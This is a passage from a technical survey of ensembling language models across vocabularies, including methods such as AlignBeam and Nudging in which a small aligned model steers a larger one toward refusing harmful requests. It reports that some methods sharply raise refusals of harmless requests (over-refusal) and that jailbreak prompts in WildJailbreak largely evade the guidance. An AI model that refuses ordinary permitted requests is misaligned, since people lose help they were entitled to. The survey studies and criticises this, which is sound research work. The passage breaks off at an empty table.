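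Fu and colleagues got a much less favourable result on H100 GPUs. One 7B model generated about 54 tokens per second, three models running in turn generated 17, and three running in parallel generated 32. In the four ensembles they tested, running the models in parallel took 11 to 13 ms more per token than running a single model. They attribute the delay to communication between the GPUs after every token. On RTX 3090 GPUs, which exchange data more slowly, running the models in parallel was slower than running them in turn. The parallel tests used GaC's own implementation, so the difference from GaC's published figures probably comes from the hardware and the surrounding software.

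### Aligning the vocabularies

The table below compares the alignment step for Llama 3 and Qwen2. The numbers of entries come from Yao and colleagues. The memory figures are calculated from the vocabulary sizes, at two bytes per matrix entry and four per stored position. The times come from other pairs of models.

| Method | Entries handled per step | Prepared in advance | Memory for it | Reported extra time |
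|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeePEn | 109,566 | similarity of every token to every shared token | about 61 GB | 7% to 29% per step |
| GaC | 170,336 | each token's position in the merged list | about 1 MB | 0.4 to 3.6 ms per token for five pairs, 10.7 ms for a sixth |
| UniTE | about 14 | nothing | none | about 10 ms per token |

DeePEn needs a lot of memory when the models have large vocabularies. Its matrix for Llama 3 has 128,256 rows and 109,566 columns and takes 28 GB, and the one for Qwen2 takes 33 GB. When Yao and colleagues tried this pair on GPUs with 46 GB each, DeePEn ran out of memory. Even if each matrix were on the same GPU as its model, Qwen2-7B's weights and matrix would need about 48 GB. For Mistral and OpenChat, which have about 32,000 tokens each, the two matrices together take only about 4 GB. Comparing tokens with only some of the shared tokens would save memory, but Huang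 and colleagues found that using more of them improved accuracy.

GaC's matrices take little memory because each row contains a single 1, and a program needs to store only its position. Storing every zero as well would take about 95 GB for this pair. The tables that MinED and EVA prepare are also small.

The number of entries is a poor predictor of speed. GaC's 170,336 probabilities take up about a third of a megabyte, whereas a GPU reads some 16 GB of weights to run one 8B model. Cutting the list to 14 entries should therefore save very little time on a GPU. Yet Yao and colleagues found UniTE substantially faster than GaC and DeePEn. The difference probably comes more from the details of each program, such as how it moves data and calls the tokenizers, than from the number of entries.

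The published times are also hard to compare because they were measured on different hardware. UniTE took 87.78 ms per token on L40 GPUs, which implies about 78 ms for a single model. OpenChat took 28 ms in GaC's tests on A100s, and similar models took about 18 ms in the tests on H100s. An extra 10 ms would add about 13% to the single-model time on L40s but more than half to the time on H100s. The GaC paper quotes DeePEn's range as a percentage, which can't be converted to milliseconds without the models' own running times. GaC's figures are the time beyond the slower model in each pair, so they include communication as well as alignment.

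### Repairing the KV cache

A model's cached results for a token depend on that token and the ones before it, so the whole cache stays valid if the program only adds tokens at the end. GaC does this when it combines predictions at every step. If a model needs two tokens to represent the chosen text, it can process both in one pass.

Re-encoding the whole text can change tokens that the model has already processed. Suppose model A's sequence ends with " King", " Jam" and "es", and re-encoding turns the last two tokens into " James". The program can keep the results up to and including " King", but it has to delete those for " Jam" and "es". The model then processes " James".

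The simplest alternative is to discard the cache and reprocess the text at every step, but the amount of computation grows quickly. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the model would process 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 tokens instead of 1,000, not counting the prompt. Yun and colleagues say that earlier ensembling methods typically left cache management to future work. Their program deletes a fixed number of recent tokens from every model's cache after each combined choice, so the cache matches the text again.

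The repair reprocesses a few tokens, which takes hardly longer than generating one. This is because a GPU spends most of each step reading the model's weights, and it reads them once per pass, whether the pass covers one token or five. The faster methods below all rely on this.

### Generating one byte at a time

Byte-level ensembles don't need a table that maps one vocabulary to another, but they take several steps per token. An English token has about four bytes on average, and the models must exchange predictions after each byte. If every exchange took 11 to 13 ms, as in the tests on H100s, communication alone would take around 50 ms per token.

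Each model also has to process extra tokens, because a byte-level program keeps track of several ways to split the latest text. Hayase and colleagues counted the tokens a model processes for texts that its own tokenizer splits into 23.51 tokens on average:

| Method | Tokens processed | Extra |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoding | 23.51 | |
| Phan and colleagues | 72.99 | 49.47 |
| Phan and colleagues, reusing cached results | 25.61 | 2.09 |
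| ByteSampler | 24.24 | 0.72 |

ByteSampler's overhead is 65% lower than that of the next best method. The overhead recurs with every byte, so at four bytes per token, the model processes about three extra tokens for each token of text with ByteSampler, compared with about eight with the earlier method. ByteSampler's bookkeeping outside the model takes constant time for each new character, while the earlier method's takes longer as the text grows.

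A program that runs a single model can avoid most of this overhead by using ByteSampler only at the end of the prompt and then generating whole tokens. An ensemble over bytes can't do this, because it has to combine the models' predictions at every byte.

### GaC's confidence threshold

Most tokens in an answer are easy to predict, and combining models doesn't change them. GaC can therefore run one model, the gate, first at each step. If the gate's most likely token has a probability above a set threshold, GaC accepts that token without running the other models. Otherwise, it runs them too.

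With OpenChat as the gate and a threshold of 0.5, the program combined predictions for only 7.68% of the tokens. The time per token rose from 28.01 to 31.34 ms, compared with 51.32 ms when combining at every step. OpenChat's average score over five benchmarks rose from 55.63 to 58.01 with the threshold, and to 59.66 when combining at every step. The threshold kept about 60% of the gain with about 14% of the extra time.

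Yu and colleagues also paired gate models with much larger ones. When the larger model was Llama 3 70B, the program used that model's prediction alone instead of averaging, because averaging is harmful when the models differ greatly in ability. All the results below use a threshold of 0.5.

| Gate and second model | Second model used for | Time per token, gate alone | Time per token, both | Score, gate alone | Score, both |
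|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat, SOLAR | 7.68% | 28.01 ms | 31.34 ms | 55.63 | 58.01 |
| Phi-3-mini, Llama 3 70B | 7.59% | 31.82 ms | 51.61 ms | 53.43 | 59.19 |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | 9.30% | 34.30 ms | 68.97 ms | 56.04 | 61.62 |
| Qwen1.5-32B, Qwen1.5-72B | 6.31% | 59.01 ms | 77.86 ms | 58.10 | 60.96 |

The last pair scored slightly higher than Qwen1.5-72B alone (60.55) and took about a quarter less time per token.

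These times could probably be much lower. Each call to one of the 70B or 72B models took about 260 to 370 ms (the extra time divided by the share of tokens that used the large model), or 1.7 to 2.9 times as long as that model normally takes per token. The likely reason is that the large model had to reprocess the whole text at every call. A model that is skipped at most steps has no KV cache entries for the text written in the meantime, and Yu and colleagues switched off the caches of all models except the gate.

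### SAFE

A threshold on confidence ignores where the models split the text. SAFE (short for "Stable And Fast LLM Ensembling"), which Yun and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, takes both into account. It borrows from speculative decoding, a way to speed up a large model by letting a small one draft several tokens that the large one then checks together. In SAFE, the best-performing model is the drafter and the others are verifiers:

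1. The drafter generates five tokens.
2. Each verifier re-encodes the draft with its own tokenizer and computes its predictions for the whole draft in one pass.
3. The program looks for the first drafted token where combining is both safe and necessary. It is safe if every verifier also ends a token just before that point. It is unnecessary if the drafted text is every verifier's first choice, or if its average probability over all models exceeds 0.5.
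4. At that token, the program combines the predictions with GaC or UniTE and writes the winner. The drafter continues from there. If there is no such token, the program keeps the whole draft.

Suppose the drafter splits "Incorrect" into "Inc", "orr" and "ect", while a verifier has the whole word as one token. The program may combine their predictions before "Inc" or after "ect", but not in between, because the verifier would have to continue from a split that its own tokenizer would not produce.

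SAFE also gets the name right in the James example, where GaC alone would have picked " John". If model B drafts " Jam" and "es", model A re-encodes them as " James", which is A's first choice. The program accepts " Jam", and then accepts "es" because A would not split the name there.

Yun and colleagues prove that the steps SAFE skips would not have changed the ensemble's greedy choice. But the proof assumes that the verifier's and drafter's tokens correspond, as if A's " James" and B's " Jam" were the same entry. GaC treats them as different tokens, so SAFE can change GaC's choice, in this case for the better.

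The next table gives scores averaged over five benchmarks on which the models wrote out their reasoning. The last column gives the range across the benchmarks.

| Models | Best single model | UniTE at every step | UniTE with SAFE | Tokens combined with SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 82.87 | 75.12 | 84.20 | 4% to 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 81.40 | 62.85 | 83.63 | 5% to 19% |
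| InternLM3-8B, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 82.87 | 80.34 | 83.09 | 5% to 18% |
| All three | 82.87 | 81.17 | 84.59 | 4% to 19% |

SAFE turned losses of up to 18.6 points into gains of 0.2 to 2.2 points. When the models answered questions directly, without reasoning, SAFE did not change UniTE's scores.

Much of this improvement may come from combining less often. Even without SAFE, GaC with its confidence threshold beat the best single model on average for all three pairs, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Adding SAFE gained only another 0.5 to 0.6 points. A model is usually confident in the middle of a word, so the threshold happens to avoid most of the harmful splits, but not all. On a chemistry question, for example, GaC wrote the "I" of the symbol for iodide ions and then repeated a stray character.

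Long mathematical answers needed the least combining. UniTE with SAFE combined the models' predictions for 4.85% of tokens on the mathematics benchmarks and 15.24% on the others. Yun and colleagues attribute this to equations, which leave the models little room to differ. On MATH500, GaC with SAFE combined InternLM3's and Qwen2.5's predictions for just 0.71% of tokens and scored 76.0, compared with 74.8 for the better model alone. The gain is only six problems out of 500, but it suggests that combining predictions at a few well-chosen steps can help.

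On RTX 3090 GPUs, SAFE was about as fast as a single model for answers of several hundred tokens. Only the drafter generates one token at a time, while the verifiers process the text in larger pieces. Longer drafts did not reduce accuracy, but they slowed generation because the program had to discard more drafted tokens after each correction. Accuracy was slightly lower with three-token drafts, probably because they were too short to show where the verifiers would split the text.

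SAFE still needs well-matched models. With 32B versions of Qwen2.5 and EXAONE-3.5, GaC with SAFE scored 81.6 on MATH500, just above the better model's 80.8. On MMLU-Redux, where the two models' scores were more than 5 points apart, it scored 83.79, below the better model's 84.54. The experiments limited answers to 2,048 tokens and left out models trained to reason at length, which often write much longer answers.

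### AdaFuse

*AdaFuse* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the number of combined steps. Each model writes up to three whole words, then all the models score every candidate by its average log-probability per token, and the program keeps the one with the best average score. This resembles Cool-Fusion, but the length of the candidates varies with confidence. At the start of each word, the program subtracts the second-highest token probability from the highest. If the difference is at least 0.7, the model may go on to another word. Otherwise, it stops so that the models can compare candidates.

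The number of words per round depended on the task. On NQ, which has short factual answers, 80% of rounds produced one word. In German-to-English translation, 46% produced three words, and the average was about 2.1.

Cui and colleagues used AdaFuse to combine Llama 3.1 8B with Mistral-7B and tested it on three question-answering tests, GSM8K and translation in two directions. AdaFuse averaged 63.23, while Llama alone averaged 57.92. The best earlier ensembling method has a reported average of 59.16, but its six listed scores average 57.48. AdaFuse scored higher than both models on every test except GSM8K, where it scored 79.15 and Llama alone scored 81.05. The earlier ensembling methods all scored below 68 on GSM8K, and this test accounts for almost half of AdaFuse's lead over the best of them.

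AdaFuse took about as long as UniTE on A100 GPUs and was substantially faster than DeePEn. Cui and colleagues note that writing and scoring candidates takes more passes through the models than ordinary generation, but the models exchange results less often when a round produces several words. They timed AdaFuse only on NQ, where most rounds produce a single word, so it could save more time on longer text.

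### Running one model per step

The Mixture-model-like Ensemble of Fu and colleagues samples from one randomly chosen model at each step instead of averaging all the models' predictions. The table shows how many tokens per second each way of running the models generated on H100 GPUs.

| Models | Single model | All models in turn | All models in parallel | One random model per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
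| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.68 | 32.71 | 34.58 | 58.25 |
| OpenChat, Nous-Hermes | 54.83 | 27.16 | 34.24 | 51.33 |
| OpenChat, Nous-Hermes, OpenHermes | 54.71 | 17.43 | 31.74 | 46.22 |
| OpenChat, DeepSeek-7B, Mistral-7B | 54.42 | 17.21 | 31.55 | 46.17 |

The method was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running all the models in turn, and about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as running them in parallel. The parallel comparison is fairer if enough GPUs are available. All the models still have to stay in memory.

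When the program picks a model, that model's KV cache lacks the tokens that other models have generated since its last turn, so the model first processes all the added text in a single pass. This adds a little time. Ensembles of two models ran at 91% to 94% of a single model's speed, and ensembles of three ran at about 85%.

The method works with different vocabularies, as in the last row of the table. The method matches the average exactly with GaC's mapping but not with UniTE's. It saves no time under greedy decoding, which needs every model's prediction.

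The shortcut does not carry over to logit arithmetic, which multiplies and divides probabilities instead of averaging them. Fu and colleagues show that a program can run one model alone on a fixed share $\lambda$ of the steps only if the combined distribution $C$ satisfies

$$C(t) \ge \lambda\,p(t) \quad \text{for every token } t$$

where $p$ is that model's own distribution. An average always meets this condition, with $\lambda$ equal to the model's weight. Proxy-tuning can break it, since its purpose is often to make some of the target model's likely tokens very unlikely.

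Suppose there are only two tokens, and the target and the untuned small model each give the harmful one a probability of 0.50. Training has lowered it to 0.005 in the tuned small model, so the combined probability is also 0.005. If the program ran the target alone on 10% of the steps, those steps alone would produce the harmful token 5% of the time, ten times too often. Here $\lambda$ can be at most 0.01, and this limit shrinks as training suppresses a token more strongly. The program would also have to know a safe value of $\lambda$ before running the small models. So in general, a program that steers a large model by proxy-tuning has to run all three models at every step.

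## What happens when a small aligned model guides a larger one with another vocabulary?

Averaging makes sense when each model may be more accurate than the others on some topics. A guide model is usually less accurate than its target on almost every topic, but it is useful because its developers trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The target never had this alignment training, or partly lost its effects through later training on a specialty. The program should therefore transfer only the changes that alignment training made to the guide's predictions.

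### Mapping a ratio instead of a distribution

Proxy-tuning guides the target by multiplying its probability for each token by the ratio of the guide's probabilities after and before alignment. Suppose a user makes a harmful request, and the target's answer can begin with one of three words. The guide's vocabulary lacks the third.

| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
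| Guide before alignment | 0.80 | 0.20 | missing |
| Guide after alignment | 0.20 | 0.80 | missing |
| Ratio, after to before | 0.25 | 4 | 1 (assumed) |
| Target multiplied by the ratio, rescaled | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Equal average of target and aligned guide | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Both rules make "Sorry" the most likely first word, but sampling from the average still produces "Sure" 40% of the time. Averaging also halves the probability of "Unfortunately", which could also start a refusal, only because the guide has no such token.

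On a question of fact, averaging can replace the target's right answer with the guide's wrong one. Suppose the target gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3, while the guide gives them 0.2 and 0.7, both before and after alignment. The averages are 0.4 for the right answer and 0.5 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer becomes more likely. Proxy-tuning uses the ratio of the guide's probabilities after and before alignment, which is 1 for both answers, so the target still prefers the right one.

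Counting a missing token as 0 works in an average but gives 0/0 in a ratio. Adding a tiny number to avoid the division by zero makes the result depend on that number. If the mapping happens to give the token a probability of 0.0001 before alignment and 0.000001 after, the ratio is 0.01, which almost removes "Unfortunately" from the prediction. Either probability would barely change an average.

The neutral value is a ratio of 1, or a difference of 0 between log-probabilities. A difference of 0 between raw logits is not neutral, because adding the same constant to all of a model's logits doesn't change its predictions. For example, adding 5 to all the aligned guide's logits would multiply the weight of every token it has by $e^5$, about 148, relative to every token it lacks. The program should therefore apply softmax and take logarithms before subtracting.

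Errors in the mapping also affect ratios more than averages. Suppose alignment raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.020, a factor of 20, and a faulty mapping adds 0.05 from an unrelated token to both probabilities. The ratio becomes 0.070/0.051, or about 1.4, which hides most of the effect of alignment. In an equal average with the target model, the same error adds only 0.025 to the token's probability.

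In another way, ratios are easier to map than probabilities. Copying one token's probability to several others counts it more than once, but a ratio can be copied because ratios don't have to add up to 1. If alignment makes "sorry" four times as likely in the guide, a program can apply the factor of 4 to every spelling of the word in the target's vocabulary. The program can therefore give every target token a ratio by finding the closest guide token to each one.

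When the guide's vocabulary splits a word into pieces, the program can use the first piece's ratio for the whole word. Suppose alignment raises the probability of "Un" from 0.01 to 0.10, and that of "fortunately" after "Un" from 0.20 to 0.90. The first piece's ratio is 10, while the whole word's ratio is 0.09/0.002, or 45. Using 10 understates the change, but both ratios are above 1, so they favor the word. The first piece's ratio would be exact if alignment had not changed the second piece's probability.

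Even with a shared vocabulary, the ratio can transfer more than intended. *On Giant's Shoulders* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) steered Llama 2 13B with a 1.1B model that uses the same tokens. It raises the ratio to a power $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the guidance. Ordinary proxy-tuning uses $\alpha=1$.

| Benchmark | Target alone | Tuned 1.1B guide alone | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α chosen at each step |
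|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.90 | 12.51 | 16.91 | 18.27 |
| TriviaQA | 36.44 | 33.66 | 48.74 | 53.81 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.13 | 29.01 | 31.48 | 37.05 |
| MMLU | 51.25 | 37.26 | 39.88 | 48.32 |

On TruthfulQA and MMLU, the guide made the target much worse. Training a small model evidently also changes which wrong answers it favours, and the ratio includes those changes. The last column shows results when the program chooses $\alpha$ at each step so that the target's distribution moves about as far, in KL divergence, as the small model's did. This only reduced the losses. With a tuned 7B guide and $\alpha=1$, the target scored 61.02 on TruthfulQA and 56.24 on MMLU, so the losses came from using a very small guide, not from the formula.

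### Proxy-tuning over bytes

Computing the ratio over bytes removes the problem of missing tokens. Hayase and colleagues did this with ByteSampler to steer the untuned Llama 3.1 8B. Their guide was OLMo2-1B, with its instruct version as the tuned model and its base version as the untuned one.

In the example above, "Sure" and "Sorry" begin with the same letter, so the guide's ratio for "S" is 1. If the ratio for "U" is also 1, the probabilities for the first byte don't change. After "S", the target gives "u" 0.75 and "o" 0.25. Multiplying these by the ratios of 0.25 and 4 and rescaling gives 0.16 and 0.84. The final probabilities are 0.13 for "Sure", 0.67 for "Sorry" and 0.20 for "Unfortunately". They differ slightly from the whole-token results because the program rescales after every byte.

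AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers an answer to that of a reference model, with a correction for length.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B alone | OLMo2-1B-Instruct alone | Steered Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The GSM8K result is the strongest. The prompt included five solved problems that showed the untuned Llama the expected format, yet the steered model still scored more than 20 points above either model alone. The MMLU gain is harder to interpret because the prompt had no examples and Llama's score of 27.8 is close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Much of the gain probably comes from getting Llama to reason and give a usable answer, using knowledge it already had.

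The steered model and the guide are tied on AlpacaEval 2, although Hayase and colleagues write that the steered model consistently outperforms the guide. So for open-ended instructions, running the 8B model brought no measurable benefit over using the 1B guide alone. None of the three tests measures whether the steered model refuses harmful requests.

The main drawback is slower generation. Llama 3.1 8B alone took 2.85 seconds to generate 512 bytes token by token and 13.7 seconds byte by byte, about 4.8 times as long. Running the two small models takes additional time.

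### Training a small model to output the change

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-model Control*, train a tiny "delta model" whose logits directly represent the change that alignment should make. The program then needs no untuned copy of the guide, so it runs two models instead of three.

The method assumes that the same training changes different models in similar ways. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral-7B on instructions answered by GPT-4, then measured the distance between the resulting changes in log-probabilities. For Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B, the distance was 1.05, compared with 4.76 when Llama was trained on GSM8K instead. The other two pairs showed the same pattern.

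The delta model has 110 million parameters. It learns alongside a frozen Llama 2 7B, which serves as a template, and afterwards it can steer other models:

$$s(t) = \log p_{\text{target}}(t) + \alpha\, d(m(t))$$

Here $d$ is the delta model's logit, and $m(t)$ is the delta-model token matched to the target's token $t$. Wu and colleagues deliberately leave $d$ as a raw logit. If $d$ were a log-probability, it would never be positive, so an unmatched token with a value of 0 would gain on every matched token. For example, its probability would rise by a factor of about 22,000 relative to that of a token with $d=-10$.

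The matching rule, PM-MinED, selects the delta-model token with the smallest edit distance from the target's token, as MinED does, but only among tokens that begin with the target's token or are a prefix of it. For "ultimate", plain MinED may select "estimate", which is two edits away. PM-MinED compares only tokens such as "ultimately", "ult" and "u", and selects "ultimately", also two edits away. In the James example, the prefix condition excludes " Games", so PM-MinED matches " James" to " Jam", the correct first piece.

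AlpacaEval, the predecessor of AlpacaEval 2, has 805 instructions. Its score is the share of answers that GPT-4 prefers to those of an older OpenAI model. The same delta model steered all four targets below. The LoRA results are for comparison and come from training each model separately, using small matrices added to it.

| Target | Alone | With the delta model | With LoRA | Share of LoRA's gain |
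|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.22 | 30.41 | 68.18 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.34 | 39.04 | 75.16 | 48% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.55 | 49.81 | out of memory | |
| Mistral-7B | 6.83 | 33.29 | 79.91 | 36% |

Mistral-7B is the only target with a different vocabulary, and it gained about as many points as Llama 2 7B, the template. But this is an easy case, since the two vocabularies share about three quarters of their tokens. Without the prefix condition, Mistral scored 30.19, which differs from its score with the condition by about 25 of the 805 instructions. When Chen and colleagues tried the same condition in distillation, it did slightly worse than plain MinED, so the evidence for the condition is mixed.

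Ordinary proxy-tuning with a tuned and an untuned 110M model did far worse, raising Llama 2 13B only to 10.47 and lowering the 70B model to 8.59. A model this small learns little from instructions by itself, so the ratio of its tuned to untuned probabilities gives the larger model little useful guidance. Training it together with a 7B template avoids this limit.

Wu and colleagues also report that a delta model with 15 million parameters raised the 70B model to 72%, but that test used only the first 50 instructions. The 110M model scored 74% on those 50 and 49.81% on all 805, so the first 50 are much easier than the rest.

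In a second experiment, the delta model learned to block some of the information that the target models had memorized about invented authors. On Mistral-7B, the overlap between the model's answers and the forbidden facts fell from 1.00 to 0.00. The overlap for facts it was supposed to keep fell only from 1.00 to 0.99, but scores on questions about real authors fell more, from 0.84 to 0.73. The learned change therefore worked on a model with another vocabulary, but it also affected related knowledge that it should have left alone.

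Wu and colleagues note that the delta model cannot adjust tokens from languages that its vocabulary doesn't cover. If the delta model were trained to make a target refuse harmful requests, the target might still answer a harmful request written in such a language.

### AlignBeam

AlignBeam, which Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) published in June 2026, is aimed at specialist models that have lost their safety training. Its guide is an ordinary aligned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the program needs no untuned copy of it. An answer takes four steps:

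1. The program decodes each of the guide's 50 likeliest tokens to text and re-encodes that text with the target's tokenizer. If the result is a single target token $u$, its score is $\alpha\,p_{\text{guide}}(t) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{target}}(u)$, with $\alpha=0.5$ by default. The program then rescales the scores.
2. The three highest-scoring tokens each start a candidate answer.
3. The program extends every candidate for a few more tokens by the same rule, for six mixed steps in most tests.
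4. The target finishes each candidate alone. A judge model rates the harm in each one, and the program returns the safest.

This rule averages two distributions and keeps only the tokens that the guide proposes. In the example, "Unfortunately" gets 0 because the guide cannot propose it, and "Sure" and "Sorry" get 0.44 and 0.56. When the vocabularies differ, about 12% of the guide's tokens do not become a single target token. The program drops these by default, but one variant keeps the first piece of each. With DeepSeek-Math as the target, this variant raised refusals on AdvBench, a set of directly harmful requests, from 80.6% to 93.8%.

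Averaging carries over the guide's whole distribution, including errors caused by gaps in its knowledge, but here the mixing covers only the first few tokens. This is enough to start a refusal, and the target generates the rest of the answer without the guide. With $\alpha$ at 0.85, three mixed steps raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on AdvBench from 17.5% to 92.7%, and twenty steps raised it only to 97.3%.

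HarmBench is another set of harmful requests, and WildJailbreak contains such requests hidden in longer, misleading prompts. The table gives the percentage of refusals before and after.

| Target | AdvBench | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (untuned) | 17.5 → 94.4 | 15.0 → 79.6 | 13.3 → 19.7 |
| MedLlama-3-8B (medicine) | 40.2 → 91.7 | 16.8 → 78.4 | 14.1 → 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B (finance) | 29.6 → 94.8 | 23.4 → 79.6 | 42.7 → 33.2 |
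| DeepSeek-Math-7B (mathematics) | 11.2 → 80.6 | 12.6 → 63.5 | 11.5 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (guide's vocabulary) | 91.9 → 95.8 | 61.7 → 80.8 | 16.1 → 20.9 |
| Average | 38.1 → 91.5 | 25.9 → 76.4 | 19.5 → 21.0 |

The averages include a target that shares the guide's vocabulary and already refused most AdvBench requests. For the four targets with a different vocabulary, the AdvBench average rose from 24.6% to 90.4%, so a vocabulary mismatch does not prevent the transfer of simple refusals.

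The refusal rate is a crude measure because it counts any answer that contains one of 22 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "sorry". It misses refusals that are worded differently. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was the guide, the rate on AdvBench was only 7.1%, although a separate judge model rated 99.6% of the answers harmless. It also counts answers that apologize and then comply as refusals. DeepSeek-Math often gave such answers after six mixed steps, so Chawla and colleagues used twenty for that model. By the judge's count, which treats incoherent answers as harmless, the average share of harmless answers on AdvBench rose from 66.5% to 97.2%.

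The main weakness is on WildJailbreak, where the average refusal rate rose by only 1.5 points. Chawla and colleagues explain that these prompts spread the harmful content over a longer answer, while the guide affects only the first few tokens. The drop for the finance model is probably a flaw of the phrase count, because the model's cautious wording before guidance happened to match the phrase list. But the judge's count for that model also changed little, from 43.2% to 41.4%.

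### Where AlignBeam's refusals come from

To separate the effect of alignment from the rest of the method, Chawla and colleagues replaced the guide with the untuned version of the same Qwen model. They also tested a much simpler method that uses no guide and starts every answer with "I cannot comply with that request because". The target in the next table is Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns show refusals of harmless requests, so lower is better.

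| Method | AdvBench | HarmBench | OR-Bench-Hard, harmless | JBB-Benign, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 17.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| AlignBeam, untuned guide | 69.4 | 52.1 | 25.4 | not given |
| AlignBeam, aligned guide | 94.4 | 79.6 | 22.3 | 26.0 |
| Fixed refusal opening | 97.7 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard, filtering prompts | 99.4 | 98.2 | 34.5 | 38.0 |

With the untuned guide, AlignBeam still achieved about two thirds of its gain on AdvBench and more than half on HarmBench. Chawla and colleagues credit this share to beam search, meaning the use of three candidates and the choice among them, but their other tests suggest otherwise. With the three candidates and the judge but no mixed steps, refusals on AdvBench reached only 30.4%. When they removed the judge and kept the top-scoring candidate, refusals rose from 94.4% to 97.9%.

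A likelier explanation is that the untuned Qwen model already tends to refuse. The related Qwen3-8B-Base, also untuned, refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests without any guide. If this is the explanation, mixing in the guide's predictions produces most of the refusals, and the candidates add little. Alignment still matters, because the aligned guide led to more refusals of harmful requests and slightly fewer of harmless ones.

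The fixed opening did better than AlignBeam on both harmful sets, with less computation. But if the opening is part of the answer, every harmless request also gets a refusal, so the 29.0% presumably counts only refusal phrases in the text that follows. The baseline is not a usable product, but it shows that a high refusal rate is easy to get. A guide should therefore be judged on whether it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

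AlignBeam had mixed results on that test. Refusals of harmless requests more than doubled on both sets. On XSTest, refusals rose from 5.6% to 40.0%, which Chawla and colleagues call over-refusal. The 40.0% figure probably overstates the harm, because it appears to cover all 450 XSTest prompts, including unsafe ones that a model should refuse. Another run with the same reported settings gave a refusal rate of 24.4%.

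The effect was no weaker on a larger target, Llama 3.1 70B. With the same 3B guide, its refusals rose from 16.4% to 87.3% on AdvBench and from 9.6% to 71.9% on HarmBench. But the guide also made it more overcautious, raising refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 8.2% to 30.2%, a bigger increase than for the 8B model.

The quality of the guide mattered more. Chawla and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-7B with aligned guides of two sizes from its own family. With the 0.5B guide, it refused 70.7% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 62.8% of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard. With the 7B guide, it refused 94.6% and 41.1%, so the smaller guide led it to refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones.

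A weak guide can make a well-aligned target less safe. When Chawla and colleagues applied AlignBeam to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has had safety training, the share of WildJailbreak answers that the judge marked correct fell from 62.2% to 52.0%.

The evidence that AlignBeam preserves ability is weak. DeepSeek-Math's GSM8K score fell only from 77.0% to 76.6%, and MedLlama's score on medical questions from 13.1% to 12.7%. But Chawla and colleagues ran these tests with a single candidate and a more permissive prompt for the guide, so the experiments don't show that one setting gives both the refusals and the accuracy. MedLlama's initial score was also too low to reveal much of a loss.

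With three candidates, an answer from Llama 3.1 8B took 16.9 seconds instead of 3.3, about five times as long. About 69% of AlignBeam's time is spent finishing the candidates. With one candidate, three mixed steps and no judge, AlignBeam takes about twice as long as the target alone and keeps about 80% of the gain in refusals. Since the judge contributes little to that gain, the faster setting looks like the better choice for most uses, though dropping the judge raised refusals on XSTest from 40.0% to 46.4%.

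### Nudging

A program can also let the guide write a few words of the answer without combining any probabilities. In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024; published at ACL 2025), the target writes until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The guide then supplies the next word, up to the following space, and the target continues from the longer text. Each model re-encodes the text with its own tokenizer, so the method needs no map between vocabularies. Ending the guide's turn at a space also avoids most splits inside words. That would not help in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, and Fei and colleagues tested only English.

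The method relies on untuned models being uncertain at the points where alignment would change their predictions. Fei and colleagues checked this by comparing untuned models with their aligned versions. They counted a position as affected by alignment if the aligned model's most likely token was not among the untuned model's three most likely. In Llama 2 70B's answers to GSM8K problems, a threshold of 0.5 identified more than 80% of these positions while selecting only 11% of all tokens.

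A small guide must also choose roughly the words that a large aligned model would. At the affected positions on GSM8K, the first choice of the Llama 2 70B chat model was among the 7B chat model's top three choices 82.6% of the time. For the OLMo models, the figure was 38.0%, so small guides meet this requirement better in some model families than in others.

Fei and colleagues tested guidance across families by steering the untuned Gemma-2-27B, without giving it any solved examples:

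| Guide | GSM8K, guide alone | GSM8K, Gemma guided | MMLU, guide alone | MMLU, Gemma guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 6.7 | | 17.7 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it (same family) | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |

In each row with a guide, the pair did better than either model alone. The aligned version of Gemma-2-27B still did better, scoring 85.4 on GSM8K and 75.1 on MMLU. On MMLU, the Llama guide worked as well as the one from Gemma's own family. The Llama guide did worse on GSM8K, but it is also much weaker at mathematics, so the difference may have nothing to do with vocabularies. As with byte-level proxy-tuning, the untuned model's very low scores suggest that it often failed because it didn't answer in a usable form.

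Nudging also did better than combining probabilities when the guide came from the target's own family. Fei and colleagues averaged the scores over eleven benchmarks, with 200 questions from each:

| Target's family | Averaging with the guide | Proxy-tuning | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|
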